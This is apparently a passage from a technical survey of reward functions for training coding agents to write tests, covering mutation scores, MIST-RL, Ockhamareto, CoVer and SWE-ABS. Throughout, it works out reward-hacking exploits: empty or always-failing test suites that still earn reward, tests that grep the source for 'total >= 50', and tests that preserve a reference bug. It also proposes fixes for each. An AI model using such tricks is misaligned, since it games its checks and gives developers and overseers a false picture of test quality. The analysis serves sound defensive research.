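Even mutants that run normally can be too easy to detect. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad and colleagues, 2026) tested mutants of short Python programs against a small set of tests and a much larger one. Of the mutants from mutmut, a standard rule-based tool, only 4.4% on one benchmark and 5.7% on the other passed the small set and failed the large one. The small sets averaged 7.7 and 3 tests per program on the two benchmarks. The rest of the mutants failed to run, failed the small set, or passed everything.

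An agent can do very well on easy mutants without learning to write thorough tests. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, agents trained only on rule-based mutants wrote tests that killed every mutant on 100% of training tasks, but those tests caught only 66% of new mutants generated after the tests were frozen. With mutants from a strong language model added to training, agents killed every mutant on only 88% of training tasks, but their tests caught 85% of the new mutants. A training score near 100% may therefore mean that the mutants are too easy.

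A language model produces mutants that are harder to detect when its prompt includes the existing tests and asks for a bug that they miss. With this prompt, 87.7% and 79.1% of Kiele and colleagues' mutants passed the small test set and failed the large one, compared with 12.2% and 23.0% when the prompt left out the tests. For GRPO, the grader should use the same mutants for every rollout in a group. If it tailors the mutants to each rollout's tests, a good suite can score below a poor one because its mutants are harder to detect.

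Equivalent mutants are at the other extreme, because no sound test can kill them. Kiele and colleagues cite estimates that they make up 5–20% of all mutants, and no general procedure can identify them all. Their effect on a plain mutation score is mild. In the earlier group of four rollouts, three with the first suite for `fee` and one with the second, the second suite still scores higher after the equivalent mutant `total > 49` is added to the five. The scores change from 0.6 and 1 to 0.5 and 0.83, and the advantages from −0.1 and +0.3 to −0.08 and +0.25.

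Equivalent mutants do more harm when the reward includes a bonus for killing every mutant. No sound test can then earn the bonus, but a test can still get it by searching the source file for `total >= 50`. Whether a mutant is equivalent depends on which inputs are legal. Replacing `total >= 50` with `total > 49` changes nothing if totals are whole numbers, but if an order can total 49.50, the change is a real fault and `fee(49.5) == 5` detects it.

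### A reference with a bug of its own

All of this assumes that the reference is right. Suppose the grader's version of `fee` has `total > 50`, so it wrongly charges for an order of exactly 50. If the tool makes the same kinds of change as before, one mutant will have `>=` instead of `>`, which makes it the correct program.

| Suite | Result on the faulty reference | Mutants killed |
|---|---|---|
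| `fee(60) == 0`, `fee(10) == 5` | both pass | 3 of 5 |
| The same, plus `fee(50) == 5` | all pass | 4 of 5 |
| The same, plus `fee(50) == 0` | the new test fails | 3 of 5 |

The test that preserves the bug rejects the correct program, which counts as an extra kill. The test of the shop's actual rule fails on the reference, so the grader drops or penalizes it. Training on this task would therefore reinforce the mistake Codex made with the circle formula.

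This exploit follows from the scoring arithmetic, and no one has published how often trained agents use it. Graders could at least save the tests they discard. Otterson dropped 19 tests in 14 runs because they failed on unchanged code, which Otterson took to mean that their expected values were wrong. That is the most likely explanation, but a test that had found a real bug would also have failed on unchanged code.

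### Paying only for new kills

MIST-RL, published in March 2026, writes tests one at a time and scores each on what it adds to the earlier ones. A test that fails on the reference gets a penalty. A test that passes and kills at least one new mutant earns a reward that grows with the number of new kills, plus the small bonus for assertion quality mentioned earlier. A test that passes but kills nothing new is redundant and costs:

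penalty = 0.5 × e^(t/10)

Here *t* is the test's position in the suite. The penalty is about 0.55 for the first test and 1.36 for the tenth, so each padding test adds a larger penalty as the suite grows.

In the published algorithm, each new kill earns 1 plus a hundredth of the number of mutants, which is 1.05 for `fee` with its five mutants. If the three assertions of the second suite are written as separate tests, they earn 2.1, 1.05 and 2.1 before the quality bonus. A fourth test, `fee(70) == 0`, kills nothing new and loses 0.75. A test without assertions loses 0.55 if it comes first.

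GRPO compares rollouts with one another, so an empty test can still get a positive advantage despite its score of −0.55 if the other rollouts fail on the reference and score much lower. How often this happens depends on the penalty for a failing test, and the paper gives two values. One table lists −1, with a weight of 3 on new kills, while the algorithm and its description use −10, with a weight of 1.

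With the table's values, writing `fee(60) == 0` earns more reward on average than an empty test if the agent gets the expected value right more than 6% of the time. With the algorithm's values, the agent has to be right more than 78% of the time. The threshold is lower for functions with more mutants, since one good test can kill many at once. Anyone who reuses this reward should calculate this threshold for their own tasks before choosing the penalty.

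The description of MIST-RL's pre-filter is also puzzling. To save time, the system scores tests on only some of the mutants. According to the paper's appendix, these are the mutants that a simple smoke test can kill, or that make the reference solution fail. If the smoke test for `fee` were `fee(60) == 0`, the filter would keep two mutants and discard both threshold faults. The assertion `fee(50) == 0` would then count as redundant and reduce the agent's reward. The trained model catches a subtle off-by-one error in the paper's case study, so the appendix may describe the filter backwards. A grader should discard the mutants that a smoke test kills and score tests on the rest.

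Zhu and colleagues started from CodeRM-8B, a model already specialized in writing tests. On the benchmark HumanEval+, training raised the share of mutants killed from 45.5% to 74.0% while the average suite shrank from 7.61 tests to 6.14. Without the redundancy penalty, suites averaged 14.20 tests and the share of mutants killed stayed high. Without the rule that only new kills count, that share fell to 65.1%.

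The benefit was smaller when the researchers used the tests to choose among ten candidate programs per problem. The chosen program was correct for 48.78% of problems with MIST-RL's tests and 45.73% with CodeRM's, a difference of five problems out of 164.

### Combining correctness with mutation score

*Ockhamareto*, from August 2026, has the model write a whole suite at once and compares eight suites for each function. A suite that fails to run scores 0. Otherwise its quality is:

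quality = 0.2 × share of tests that pass on the reference + 0.8 × mutation score

| Suite for `fee` | Tests that pass | Mutation score | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assertions | 100% | 0% | 0.2 |
| First suite | 100% | 60% | 0.68 |
| Second suite | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |

The scores put the suites in the right order, but the empty suite still gets 0.2 for passing. If the other seven suites in its group fail to run, the mean is 0.025 and the empty suite gets an advantage of +0.175. If the other seven are copies of the first suite, its advantage is −0.42. Submitting an empty suite therefore works best early in training, when most attempts fail.

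If one wrong expected value forfeited the whole reward, a rough calculation suggests that trying for 0.68 would beat submitting an empty suite only if the agent succeeded more than 29% of the time. On the paper's main benchmark, 27.6% of the untrained model's tests passed on the reference. With the faulty reference above, the suite that preserves the bug scores 0.84 under the same formula, while the suite that tests for the right rule scores 0.61 if failing tests earn no kills.

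### A conciseness bonus for an empty suite

The quality formula doesn't depend on a suite's length, so *Ockhamareto* adds a bonus for short suites. A fixed penalty per test would require deciding how many extra tests each additional kill justifies. The paper avoids this with a Pareto gate, which withholds the bonus from a suite if another in the group dominates it, meaning the other is at least as good and at least as short, and strictly better in at least one of these respects. A suite that no other dominates gets 0.15, plus up to 0.15 more for having fewer tests.

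Under the printed rule, a suite with two or more tests can't dominate an empty suite with one test, however many mutants the larger suite kills. The empty suite therefore stays eligible unless another one-test suite has a higher quality score. If the empty suite also gets the full amount for shortness, its reward rises from 0.2 to 0.5.

The paper's explanation of the rule contradicts the inequality. According to this explanation, a larger and better suite always dominates one that gives up quality for size, so the smaller suite "earns nothing". In a later passage, which is consistent with the inequality, neither suite dominates if one has one more test and catches one more mutant than the other.

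The bonus can put an empty suite ahead of one with genuine tests. A dominated suite whose tests all pass earns no bonus, so it scores below 0.5 if it kills fewer than 37.5% of the mutants. The gate also counts test functions rather than assertions, so an agent can put thirty assertions into one function and qualify as maximally concise, although a developer would struggle to see which behaviour had failed.

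### Testing a fix

An obvious fix is to award the 0.2 for correctness only if the suite kills at least one mutant. The table shows how a one-test suite that calls `fee` and asserts nothing scores, assuming it gets the full bonus when eligible. The last column adds the mutant that crashes on every call. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Rule | Five ordinary mutants | With the crashing mutant |
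|---|---|---|
| As printed | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| No correctness reward without a kill | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| No conciseness bonus without a kill | 0 | 0.63 |
| Only failed assertions count as kills | 0 | 0 |

The obvious repair removes 0.2 but leaves the bonus in place. Withholding both works only until one crashing mutant provides the required kill. All three changes are necessary, but the `try` trick from earlier would still get past them unless the grader also removes mutants that crash on ordinary calls. The honest suites still score 0.68 and 1.0 on the five ordinary mutants, before any bonus.

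The drawback of this repair is that a weak model no longer earns any reward for a test suite that merely runs. As with partial credit for fail-to-pass, it is safer to help such a model by training it on good examples first.

### Credit for individual tests

Suite-level rewards also give padding tests credit for the mutants that good tests kill. *Ockhamareto* therefore credits each test with the share of mutants it is the first to kill. It subtracts the suite's average credit, halves the result, and adds that to the advantage of the test's tokens.

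For the second suite written as three tests, the credits are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. After subtracting the mean and halving, the adjustments are +0.033, −0.067 and +0.033. The test `fee(10) == 5` gets the negative adjustment, although it is the only test that detects the change from `return 5` to `return 6`. If the agent adds an empty fourth test, that test gets −0.125, by far the lowest of the four. The method therefore discourages adding empty tests to a good suite, but it doesn't penalize a suite made up entirely of empty tests, because every credit and every adjustment is then zero.

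As reported earlier, *Ockhamareto* killed 49.9% of mutants with an average of 2.60 tests on 2,126 Python functions that were not in the training data, while MIST-RL killed 31.3% with 4.67. The researchers reimplemented MIST-RL on the same 4-billion-parameter model and training data, which makes the comparison fairer but dependent on their version. Removing the conciseness bonus lowered *Ockhamareto*'s result to 40.0%, and removing per-test credit lowered it to 41.2%.

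The advantage also held on programming-contest problems, where the faults were wrong answers that people had submitted rather than planted ones, with scores of 44.6% against 32.4%. The lead was smaller on two standard benchmarks of short functions, at 81.6% against 74.5% and 67.8% against 64.0%.

However, only 68.8% of the new model's tests on the main benchmark passed on the reference, compared with 72.7% of MIST-RL's. Without per-test credit, the figure was 77.1%. On code from large projects, 57.6% of the new model's tests passed, compared with 85.0% of MIST-RL's. Tests that fail on the reference reject correct code, which is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to use them, and a weight of 0.2 on correctness may be too low to prevent this.

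The paper doesn't report how many suites lacked assertions. The large rise in mutation score rules out a general shift to such suites, but the model could still have written some for the functions on which it scored zero.

### Labelling the mutants with independent tests

*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* describes a September 2026 system in which the agent writes a repair and a test for each issue. The grader makes eight faulty variants of the repair, some with fixed rules and some with a separate language model. It then runs the issue's official tests, which the agent never sees, on each variant and keeps only those that fail. The set also includes rejected repairs from the other five rollouts.

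This step removes equivalent mutants, since they pass the official tests. It also protects against the faulty-reference problem, provided the official tests are right. However, the grader discards real faults that the official tests miss. If those tests never try an order of 50, the variant with `>` passes and is discarded, so an agent that tests the threshold gets no credit.

A line trace confirms that the agent's test runs the repaired lines, and only failed assertions count as detections. The verification score is the share of variants detected, plus 0.5 for detecting all of them. The grader subtracts 0.5 if the test accepts a repair that the official tests reject, and 0.25 if it rejects a repair that they accept. Applied to `fee` with a correct repair and the original five mutants, this gives:

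| Test | Variants detected | Verification score |
|---|---|---|
| No assertions | 0 of 5 | 0 |
| First suite | 3 of 5 | 0.6 |
| Second suite | 5 of 5 | 1.5 |
| Calls `fee(60)`, then `assert False` | 5 of 5 | 1.25 |

If the repair is wrong, an empty test accepts it and scores −0.5, which is a stronger deterrent than the zero it gets from a plain mutation score.

A test that always fails, as in the last row of the table, "detects" every variant, and the 0.25 penalty for rejecting a correct repair is too small to cancel the reward. If the repair is incorrect, there is no penalty and the test earns the maximum of 1.5. The paper presents the penalty as protection against such tests, but it doesn't work with the printed weights. The scoring would protect against them if it counted detections only from tests that pass on a known correct repair.

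The trained agent apparently didn't find this exploit, since its tests came to accept correct repairs more often. The repair's correctness also has a weight of 3 in the total reward, so the agent can't make up for a bad repair with a high verification score.

To discourage padding, the system divides the credit for each detected variant equally among the assertions that detect it. For the second suite, with every fault weighted equally, this works out differently from credit for first kills:

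| Assertion | Mutants it detects | First kills, in this order | Divided credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| `fee(60) == 0` | 2 | 2 | 0.83 |
| `fee(10) == 5` | 2 | 1 | 1.33 |
| `fee(50) == 0` | 4 | 2 | 2.83 |

Divided credit doesn't depend on the order of the tests. It also gives `fee(10) == 5` more than `fee(60) == 0`, which is reasonable because only the first detects a fault that the others miss. A copied assertion shares its credit with the original.

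The agent can revise its test up to three times, and each time it is shown the variants that the test missed. Otterson has separate evidence that this kind of feedback helps. In an experiment on four Python modules, a model that was shown the surviving mutants killed an average of 78% of them, with a 95% interval of 59% to 94%.

The researchers evaluated the tests on 270 issues held out of training, using a fixed set of correct and incorrect repairs. Before reinforcement learning, the agent's tests rejected 73.0% of incorrect repairs and accepted 72.0% of correct ones. Afterwards, they rejected 87.4% and accepted 80.0%. When training rewarded the agent only for correct repairs and not for tests, its tests rejected 78.0% and accepted 74.0%, so most of the improvement in rejecting incorrect repairs came from the rewards for testing.

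The median number of assertions per test rose from 0 to 11, while the median length fell from 42 lines to 33. This is the clearest case so far of a mutation reward turning tests without assertions into tests that detect faults. The rejection rate was 91.0% for familiar kinds of planted fault and 74.0% for natural mistakes by independent repair systems, up from 62.0% for those mistakes before reinforcement learning. The 270 issues are not a completely fresh test, because the researchers had also used them while developing the method.

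One variant of the reward subtracts credit when an assertion rejects a correct alternative repair. This variant raised the share of correct alternatives accepted from 78.0% to 84.0% without lowering the share of incorrect ones rejected. The researchers tried it only in this comparison, but it addresses the false rejections that also affect *Ockhamareto*.

### What mutation runs cost

If each rollout's test suite runs once per mutant, scoring a group of eight rollouts on a function with 100 mutants takes about 800 runs for one training example.

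*Ockhamareto* generates the mutants for each function once, in advance, and reuses them for every suite, which cuts the wait for a reward from about 110 seconds to about 1. Its training run scored 61,440 suites. Scoring them one at a time would have taken 78 days at the slower speed and 17 hours at the faster one. Even with prebuilt mutants and 128 parallel workers per training machine, running tests took about 60% of the total training time.

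A grader can also skip some runs. If a test never reaches a mutant's changed line, it can't kill that mutant, so the grader can record a survivor without running it. The grader must still count the mutant in the denominator, or mocking code would raise the score. MIST-RL stops running a mutant once any test has killed it. For the three assertions of the second suite, this takes 10 runs instead of 15. Divided credit needs all 15, because the grader must know every assertion that detects each mutant. The grader must also run the assertions separately, since a test normally stops at its first failure.

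Otterson paid between 6 and 13 cents in model fees for each single-attempt suite, but he spent more on runs he later threw out because of faults in the grader than on runs he kept. In one case, the mutation tool crashed and the result looked as if every mutant had survived. In another, the tool never picked up the newly written tests. Either fault would give a good suite a reward of zero during training. His grader now starts by running a test that should kill a known mutant, and it scores other tests only if that mutant is killed.

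## Catching tests tied to one implementation by running other programs

A mutation score rises whenever a planted change makes a test fail, even if the test reacted to a detail that no user of the software would notice. Such a test will also fail on correct programs in which that detail is different, so developers who tidy up their code have to repair the tests as well. These tests take several forms:

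- In Python, a leading underscore marks a name as internal. If the reference kept its threshold in `shop._FREE_FROM`, a test could assert that this attribute equals 50. It would fail on a correct version that writes 50 directly in the condition.
- A test that compares a whole error message or log line fails when a developer rewords it.
- A test of call order might require `checkout` to look up the customer's name before the address, although the result is the same either way.
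- A snapshot test saves a program's complete output, such as a receipt, and compares later output with the saved copy. It fails if the shop adds its phone number to the receipt.
- A test can read the source file as text and assert that it contains `total >= 50`.

Most of these can be legitimate. An issue may require a particular error message, and a shop may have to reserve stock before it charges the customer. Whether a test is too strict depends on what the specification requires, so the code alone isn't enough to decide.

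*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the astronomy library Astropy, where an error message pointed to the wrong column when required data was missing. A model-written test for the repair required the exact wording of the reference repair's message. The project's official test did too, so a repair that explained the problem clearly in other words would fail both.

### Why training can favour these tests

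This test for `fee` never calls the function:

```python
import shop

def test_fee():
    with open(shop.__file__) as source:
        assert "total >= 50" in source.read()
```

The text search runs none of the three body lines, yet it is fail-to-pass, as explained earlier. It also kills three of the five mutants, the ones that change the comparison or the number 50, so its mutation score is 0.6. The first suite, `fee(60) == 0` and `fee(10) == 5`, has the same score. With either the text search or `fee(50) == 0` added, that suite kills all five mutants.

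The earlier checks don't reliably stop it. If the test must run lines in the function's body, the agent can add calls to `fee(60)` and `fee(10)`. Replacing the body removes its text along with its behaviour, so the test fails, as a sound test would. The failure also comes from an assertion, so it counts as clean.

The text search is even safer for the agent than a real test, because a line copied from the reference always matches the reference, while the agent might miscalculate the fee for an order of exactly 50. This applies mainly to mutation rewards, where the agent can usually read the correct code. Under fail-to-pass, it sees only the buggy version and has to guess how the developers will write the fix. Nobody appears to have published how often trained agents write tests like this.

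A grader can block this trick by running the tests against compiled Python files with the source removed, because the test then fails on the reference too. But the agent could instead look for the number 50 among the function's compiled constants. Removing the source also doesn't stop tests from checking error messages or private attributes.

### Charging for the rejection of correct programs

A more general defence is to run each test on several correct programs. This one charges the right fee for every order, and the text search rejects it:

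```python
def fee(total):
    return 5 if total < 50 else 0
```

Suppose the grader has four correct versions of `fee`, and only one contains `total >= 50`. The grader takes a suite's mutation score and subtracts the share of correct versions that the suite rejects.

| Suite | Mutants killed | Correct versions rejected | Score after the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text search | 3 of 5 | 3 of 4 | −0.15 |
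| First suite | 3 of 5 | 0 of 4 | 0.6 |
| First suite plus text search | 5 of 5 | 3 of 4 | 0.25 |
| Second suite | 5 of 5 | 0 of 4 | 1.0 |

If these four suites form a GRPO group, the plain mutation score gives the last two the same advantage of +0.2. With the penalty, the suite that includes the text search gets −0.175 and the second suite gets +0.575. Adding the text search to the first suite now lowers the agent's reward, because the first suite alone gets +0.175.

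The size of the penalty for rejecting correct programs matters. The fixed penalty of 0.25 in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* was too small to cancel the reward for detecting every fault. ExecCritic's balanced accuracy weights false rejection and false acceptance equally, but its lowest tier still gives 0.2 to the text search that accepts only one of four correct repairs. A test that accepts the reference repair and rejects all four others earns the same 0.2. If the other seven rollouts in the group earn nothing, the test's advantage is +0.175. Requiring a test to accept, say, half of the correct repairs before it earns anything would remove this reward.

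### Where the other programs come from

The correct programs have to agree on the required behaviour and differ in the details that a bad test might depend on. If all four correct repairs of `fee` contained `total >= 50` and none of the incorrect ones did, the text search would have a balanced accuracy of 1 and earn ExecCritic's full reward.

That is a realistic risk for small bugs. When the repair changes one character, most successful attempts will make the same edit, and ExecCritic's removal of duplicates may leave only one. Tao and colleagues required at least six attempts per issue to train the test agent, but required a mix of correct and incorrect attempts only to train the repair agent. On an issue with no correct attempts, a test that only searches text can earn as much reward as a careful one.

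Programs are more likely to differ if their writers never saw the reference. A grader could give several models only the specification and ask each for an implementation. Programming contest submissions are another source, since many people solve the same problem independently. For code in a large project, it may be easier to have a model rewrite the reference by renaming private attributes, rewording messages that the issue doesn't specify and reordering independent calls. Each rewrite needs its own check, such as comparing its fees with the reference's for every order from 0 to 100.

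Wrong labels can be common enough to distort the reward. Yu and colleagues ran stronger tests on 11,041 repairs by 30 leading agents that had passed the official tests of SWE-bench Verified, and 2,184 of them (19.78%) failed. If training data has a similar error rate, roughly one in five programs labelled correct is wrong. If one of four programs labelled correct is wrong, a test that judges every program properly has a balanced accuracy of 0.875 and earns 0.5, while a weaker test that misses the fault could earn the full 1.0.

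Correct repairs can also be labeled incorrect. Astropy's official test would reject a sound repair with a differently worded message, so an agent would lose reward if its test accepted that repair.

### Separating tests from the reference repair

SWE-ABS, a system by Yu and colleagues, strengthens benchmarks rather than training agents, but it has the same problem of over-strict tests. A model (GPT-5 in the main experiments) reads the issue, the reference repair and the official tests, then writes additional tests. The prompt already includes instructions to check behaviour and avoid matching the repair's exact output.

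The researchers then use a second prompt, which they call test decoupling, to have the model review the tests it wrote. It looks for assertions that depend on the wording of error messages, required orderings that the issue never mentions, and any other close tie to the reference repair. The model loosens those tests and reruns them, and the system keeps the ones that the reference repair passes.

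In the Astropy example, the revised test checks for the words "expected", "found" and "first column" and the names of the two columns, instead of the full message. This is better, but a message saying that the required column was missing could still fail. Both versions also set the private attribute `_required_columns`, so they depend on where the reference stores its list.

SWE-ABS then runs the tests on other programs. A model writes up to two altered repairs per issue, each meant to be subtly wrong while still passing the official tests. Three models vote on whether each repair behaves differently from the reference. If a repair is wrong but passes the generated tests, a model adds a test to catch it. If a repair is equivalent to the reference but the tests reject it, a model loosens those tests until they accept both it and the reference.

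The voting seems reliable, since it agreed with human judgment on 98 of 100 sampled repairs. The weak point is the supply of equivalent programs, which arise only when the model fails to introduce a bug. The published example differs from the reference by a missing comment, so it would expose a test that searches for the comment but not one that relies on an error message or a private attribute.

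After both steps, the researchers inspected the tests for all 500 issues by hand and still found over-strict ones for 53 (10.6%). In one issue, pytest crashed when displaying binary data. The reference repair happened to cut the displayed text to 42 characters, though the function it used normally allows 240. A generated test required at most 42 characters, so it rejected repairs that fixed the crash but displayed more text.

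The researchers corrected these tests by hand before computing the 19.78% figure. Even after correction, tests for 45 of the 53 issues (85%) rejected at least one repair that had passed the official tests, compared with 206 of the other 447 issues (46%). Reviewers may have been more likely to notice that tests were too strict when they rejected many repairs. But the researchers could also have missed some over-strict tests, so 19.78% may be slightly too high.

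For a training reward, preparing the alternative programs once per task, as *Ockhamareto* does with mutants, makes more sense than having a model review every rollout's tests. Decoupling is still useful for cleaning up the official tests that supply the labels.

### Rewarding a test for what it reveals about correctness

In *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, Nunez and Najafirad (2026) run tests on correct and incorrect programs without choosing separate penalties for the two kinds of error. Their method, CoVer, trains one model to solve programming problems and to write tests for them.

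It is a response to what they call permissiveness collapse. If a test earns more reward when more programs pass it, a test that every program passes earns the most. Such tests are easy to write, so the model increasingly writes them.

A test in CoVer consists of an input and an expected output. It can't read the source or inspect a private attribute, but it can reject correct programs by expecting the wrong output, or by insisting on one of several valid outputs. Training on each problem works as follows:

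1. The model writes 16 programs and 32 tests.
2. Each program gets a correctness score, the share of the problem's existing tests that it passes. This score is also its reward.
3. Every program runs on every generated test, which takes 512 runs.
4. The grader keeps 16 tests. It puts malformed tests last and favours tests that have different inputs and produce different patterns of passes and failures.
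5. Each of these tests earns a reward for how much its results reveal about the correctness scores.

The fourth step can detect redundancy that isn't visible in the tests. For a problem about Fibonacci numbers, for example, one test checked the third term and another checked the fourth. Their inputs and outputs differed, but both rejected the same two programs, so the grader kept only one test.

The reward in the last step is the mutual information between the test's results and the correctness scores. It measures how much knowing whether a program passed the test reduces uncertainty about the program's score:

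mutual information = Σ P(e, v) × ln[P(e, v) ÷ (P(e) × P(v))]

*e* is a program's result, pass or fail, and *v* is its correctness score. P(e, v) is the share of programs with both that result and that score, P(e) and P(v) are the shares with each, and the sum covers every combination of *e* and *v* that occurs. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Mutual information alone would also reward a test that passes all the incorrect programs and fails all the correct ones, because its results predict correctness perfectly in reverse. CoVer therefore rewards a test only if the covariance between results and scores is positive, meaning that the programs that pass score higher on average than those that fail. The table shows this rule applied to four programs with correctness 1, 1, 0 and 0.

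| Programs that pass the test | Covariance | Mutual information | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct ones | positive | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| All four | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One correct one | positive | 0.216 | 0.216 |
| Both correct ones and one incorrect one | positive | 0.216 | 0.216 |
| Both incorrect ones | negative | 0.693 | 0 |

For the third row, the calculation is ¼ ln 2 + ¼ ln ⅔ + ½ ln 4⁄3, which is about 0.216. A test loses more than two-thirds of the maximum reward if it rejects one correct program, and it loses the same amount if it accepts one incorrect program.

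Nunez and Najafirad prove that the reward has three properties. A test that always passes or always fails earns exactly zero, because a result that never varies can't carry information. A test whose results are statistically independent of correctness earns close to zero when there are many programs. The covariance rule gives zero to a test with zero or negative covariance. A reward for the share of programs that pass has none of these properties, and it gives the always-passing test the maximum.

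The same formula would greatly reduce the reward for the text search if an agent wrote tests as code. With four correct and four incorrect versions of `fee`, a test that accepts one correct version and rejects the other seven earns 0.096, or 14% of the maximum.

### What partial correctness scores do to the reward

Early in training, most programs fail at least one existing test. If CoVer scored programs only as right or wrong, nearly all would score 0, and test results can't provide information about scores that don't vary. Partial scores solve this problem, but they also weaken the penalty for rejecting a correct program, because the formula treats each distinct score as a separate label and ignores how far apart the scores are.

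Suppose a problem requires a function `fee` and has ten existing tests. One program is correct, one wrongly uses `>` and fails one test, and two crash on every input. Their scores are 1, 0.9, 0 and 0. The test `fee(50) == 0` passes only on the correct program and earns 0.562. The wrong test `fee(50) == 5` passes only on the program with the bug and also earns 0.562. Its covariance is positive because 0.9 is well above the average score of 0.475. CoVer would give both tests the same reward, and its validity filter checks only for malformed or empty tests.

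Partial scores can also leave only a small penalty for accepting an incorrect program. In one of Nunez and Najafirad's examples, a test passes on all eight correct programs and one of eight incorrect ones. They report a reward of 0.685, just below the 0.693 for a perfect test. With all-or-nothing scores, the same test would have earned 0.497.

Sixteen programs are also a small sample, so a test whose scores are unrelated to correctness still shows, on average, some mutual information with it by chance. A standard approximation for that average is (distinct scores − 1) ÷ (2 × programs), which is 0.22 with eight distinct scores. The covariance rule removes only about half of these unrelated tests.

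Withholding reward from any test that rejects a sampled program passing all the existing tests would fix the `fee(50) == 5` case. But the existing tests may have accepted a wrong program, and then a test that correctly rejects it would also get no reward.

### What CoVer's training achieved

Nunez and Najafirad trained the 7-billion- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct, which are fairly old general-purpose models. They measured how often each model's first program was correct on five benchmarks. The average rose from 30.18% to 35.94% for the smaller model and from 35.82% to 42.90% for the larger one. ReasonFlux-Coder, which also trains a model on both roles, reached 34.52% and 42.14%.

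They then removed parts of the method from the smaller model's training:

| Version | Average |
|---|---|
| No training | 30.18% |
| Training on programs only | 33.51% |
| Pass-rate reward for tests | 33.91% |
| All 32 tests kept | 34.27% |
| All-or-nothing correctness scores | 34.75% |
| Full CoVer | 35.94% |

A second training run of the full method scored 0.61 points lower, so the smaller gaps in the table could be noise, including the 0.40 points between training on tests with a pass-rate reward and not training on tests at all. The result fits permissiveness collapse but doesn't demonstrate it, because the table reports scores for the model's programs, not the share of its tests that always pass.

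The paper also defines the pass-rate reward in two ways. In the main text, a test earns 1 if every correct program passes it and 0 otherwise. In the appendix, it earns the share of all programs that pass it. A test that always passes gets the maximum reward under both definitions, but only the appendix version lowers a test's reward for rejecting an incorrect program.

More direct evidence about the tests comes from new problems, where the researchers ran each candidate program on 16 generated tests and checked whether it was correct. They found that 4.2% of the programs that passed three or fewer tests were correct. That share rose to 17.4% for programs that passed four to seven tests, 37.1% for eight to eleven, 53.7% for twelve to fifteen and 86.8% for all 16.

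The tests are clearly informative, but they reject some correct programs and accept some wrong ones. More than half of the programs that failed between one and four tests were correct, so requiring a perfect score would discard many good programs. Of the programs with a perfect score, 13.2% were wrong. One of them had to copy one list into another but made both names refer to the same list, so a later change to one also changed the other. None of the 16 tests copied a list, changed one and then checked the other.

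### Rewards that rely on one reference program

Two other methods also train models to write an input and an expected output, but they check the output against a single correct program. *ATGEN* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) divides the reward into three equally weighted parts. A test earns the first for using the required format, the second if its expected output matches the correct program's output, and the third if it also makes a given buggy program fail.

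If each component is worth one point, an easy test that any program would pass earns two out of three. ATGen makes the third point harder to earn by looking for new buggy programs that pass the model's current tests, but an easy test still earns the other two.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address these goals in two stages in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*. In the first stage of their method, TCS, a test earns a reward of 1 if its output matches the reference and it isn't copied from the examples in the problem. They acknowledge that this can encourage trivial tests. In the second stage, a test earns 1 only if it also makes a particular incorrect program fail, so an over-permissive test earns nothing.

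Starting with the second stage would avoid rewarding trivial tests, but when they tried this, their 1.5-billion-parameter model earned almost no reward for long periods. They switch to the second stage when about 75% of the model's tests match the reference. Stopping at the first stage gave only modest gains when they used the tests to choose among candidate programs.

| Reward | Easy test that every program passes | Test that insists on the reference's answer when others are valid |
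|---|---|---|
| ATGen | 2 of 3 points | full reward if the buggy program fails |
| TCS, first stage | full reward | full reward |
| TCS, second stage | 0 | full reward if the incorrect program fails |
| CoVer | 0 | usually reduced if a correct program in the sample gives another answer |

The last column matters for problems like the sorting example, where items with equal keys can appear in any order. Neither ATGen nor TCS checks that a test accepts a second correct program, so a test that rejects one loses no reward. TCS can even reward the rejection. If the dataset's own tests require the reference's order, a correct program that orders equal items differently counts as incorrect, and the model earns 1 for a test which that program fails. A designer who uses a single reference should either leave such problems out of the training data or compare outputs with a checker that accepts every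 valid answer.

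## Judging tests with rubrics and language-model graders

Running tests on different programs shows which changes make the tests fail, but not whether they cover what the developers asked for. Suppose the task for `checkout` says that customers must pay the right amount and that a refused payment must leave the order open. A suite can kill every mutant of `fee`, accept every correct version of it, and never try a refused payment. A grader could also plant a fault in the handling of refused payments, but someone must first read the task and decide that it covers them. Similarly, the grader can list what a test replaced with mocks, but it can't tell from a run whether the replacement was reasonable.

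A rubric breaks these judgements into short yes-or-no questions, which a language model answers after reading the tests. For `checkout`, it might ask:

- Does a test check that an order of exactly 50 ships free?
- Does a test check the exact amount that `checkout` passes to `bank.pay`?
- Does a test check that a refused payment leaves the order open?
- Does every test use the project's real code, with a mock only for `bank`?

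`test_bank_called`, which only checked that a payment happened, gets a no on the second question. `test_fee_mocked` gets a no on the fourth.

Graders can instead give a score. In *VibeCheck* (2026), coding agents rate one another's unit tests from 0 to 5 on five dimensions, including whether the tests run and how strong the assertions are. It's hard to say what separates a 3 from a 4 for assertion strength, and a grader can execute the tests to see whether they run. *The Verification Horizon* warns that model judges asked for a direct score are prone to bias and inconsistent criteria. Structured rubrics brought its judges' ratings closer to human ratings and to one another, though the judges were rating front-end code and screenshots, not tests.

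A judge's default answer when in doubt also matters. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) uses a judge to check agents' work for 28 habits, including relying on tests that pass even if the code is wrong and using only inputs on which subtly wrong code also passes. The judge flags a habit only when it finds specific evidence. That suits a study of how common bad habits are, but in a reward it would let through any empty test the judge failed to recognise. Asking the judge whether the tests would fail if the fee were wrong, with "no" as the default, puts the burden of proof on the agent.

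### The three checks in SWE Atlas

The test-writing part of *SWE Atlas* combines a rubric with execution, and a submission has to pass three checks. Its 90 tasks come from 11 open-source repositories in Go, Python, C and TypeScript. Of the tasks, 44 are for integration tests, 41 for unit tests and 5 for acceptance tests, which exercise the whole application.

First, Claude Opus 4.5 compares the agent's manifest with the submitted patch. The grader runs only the tests listed in the manifest, so without this check an agent could leave out its weak tests or list tests that the project already had. According to Raghavendra and colleagues, very few submissions fail this check. A training grader could probably do this step without a model by using the test runner to list the tests that exist before and after the patch, then comparing the code of those that appear in both.

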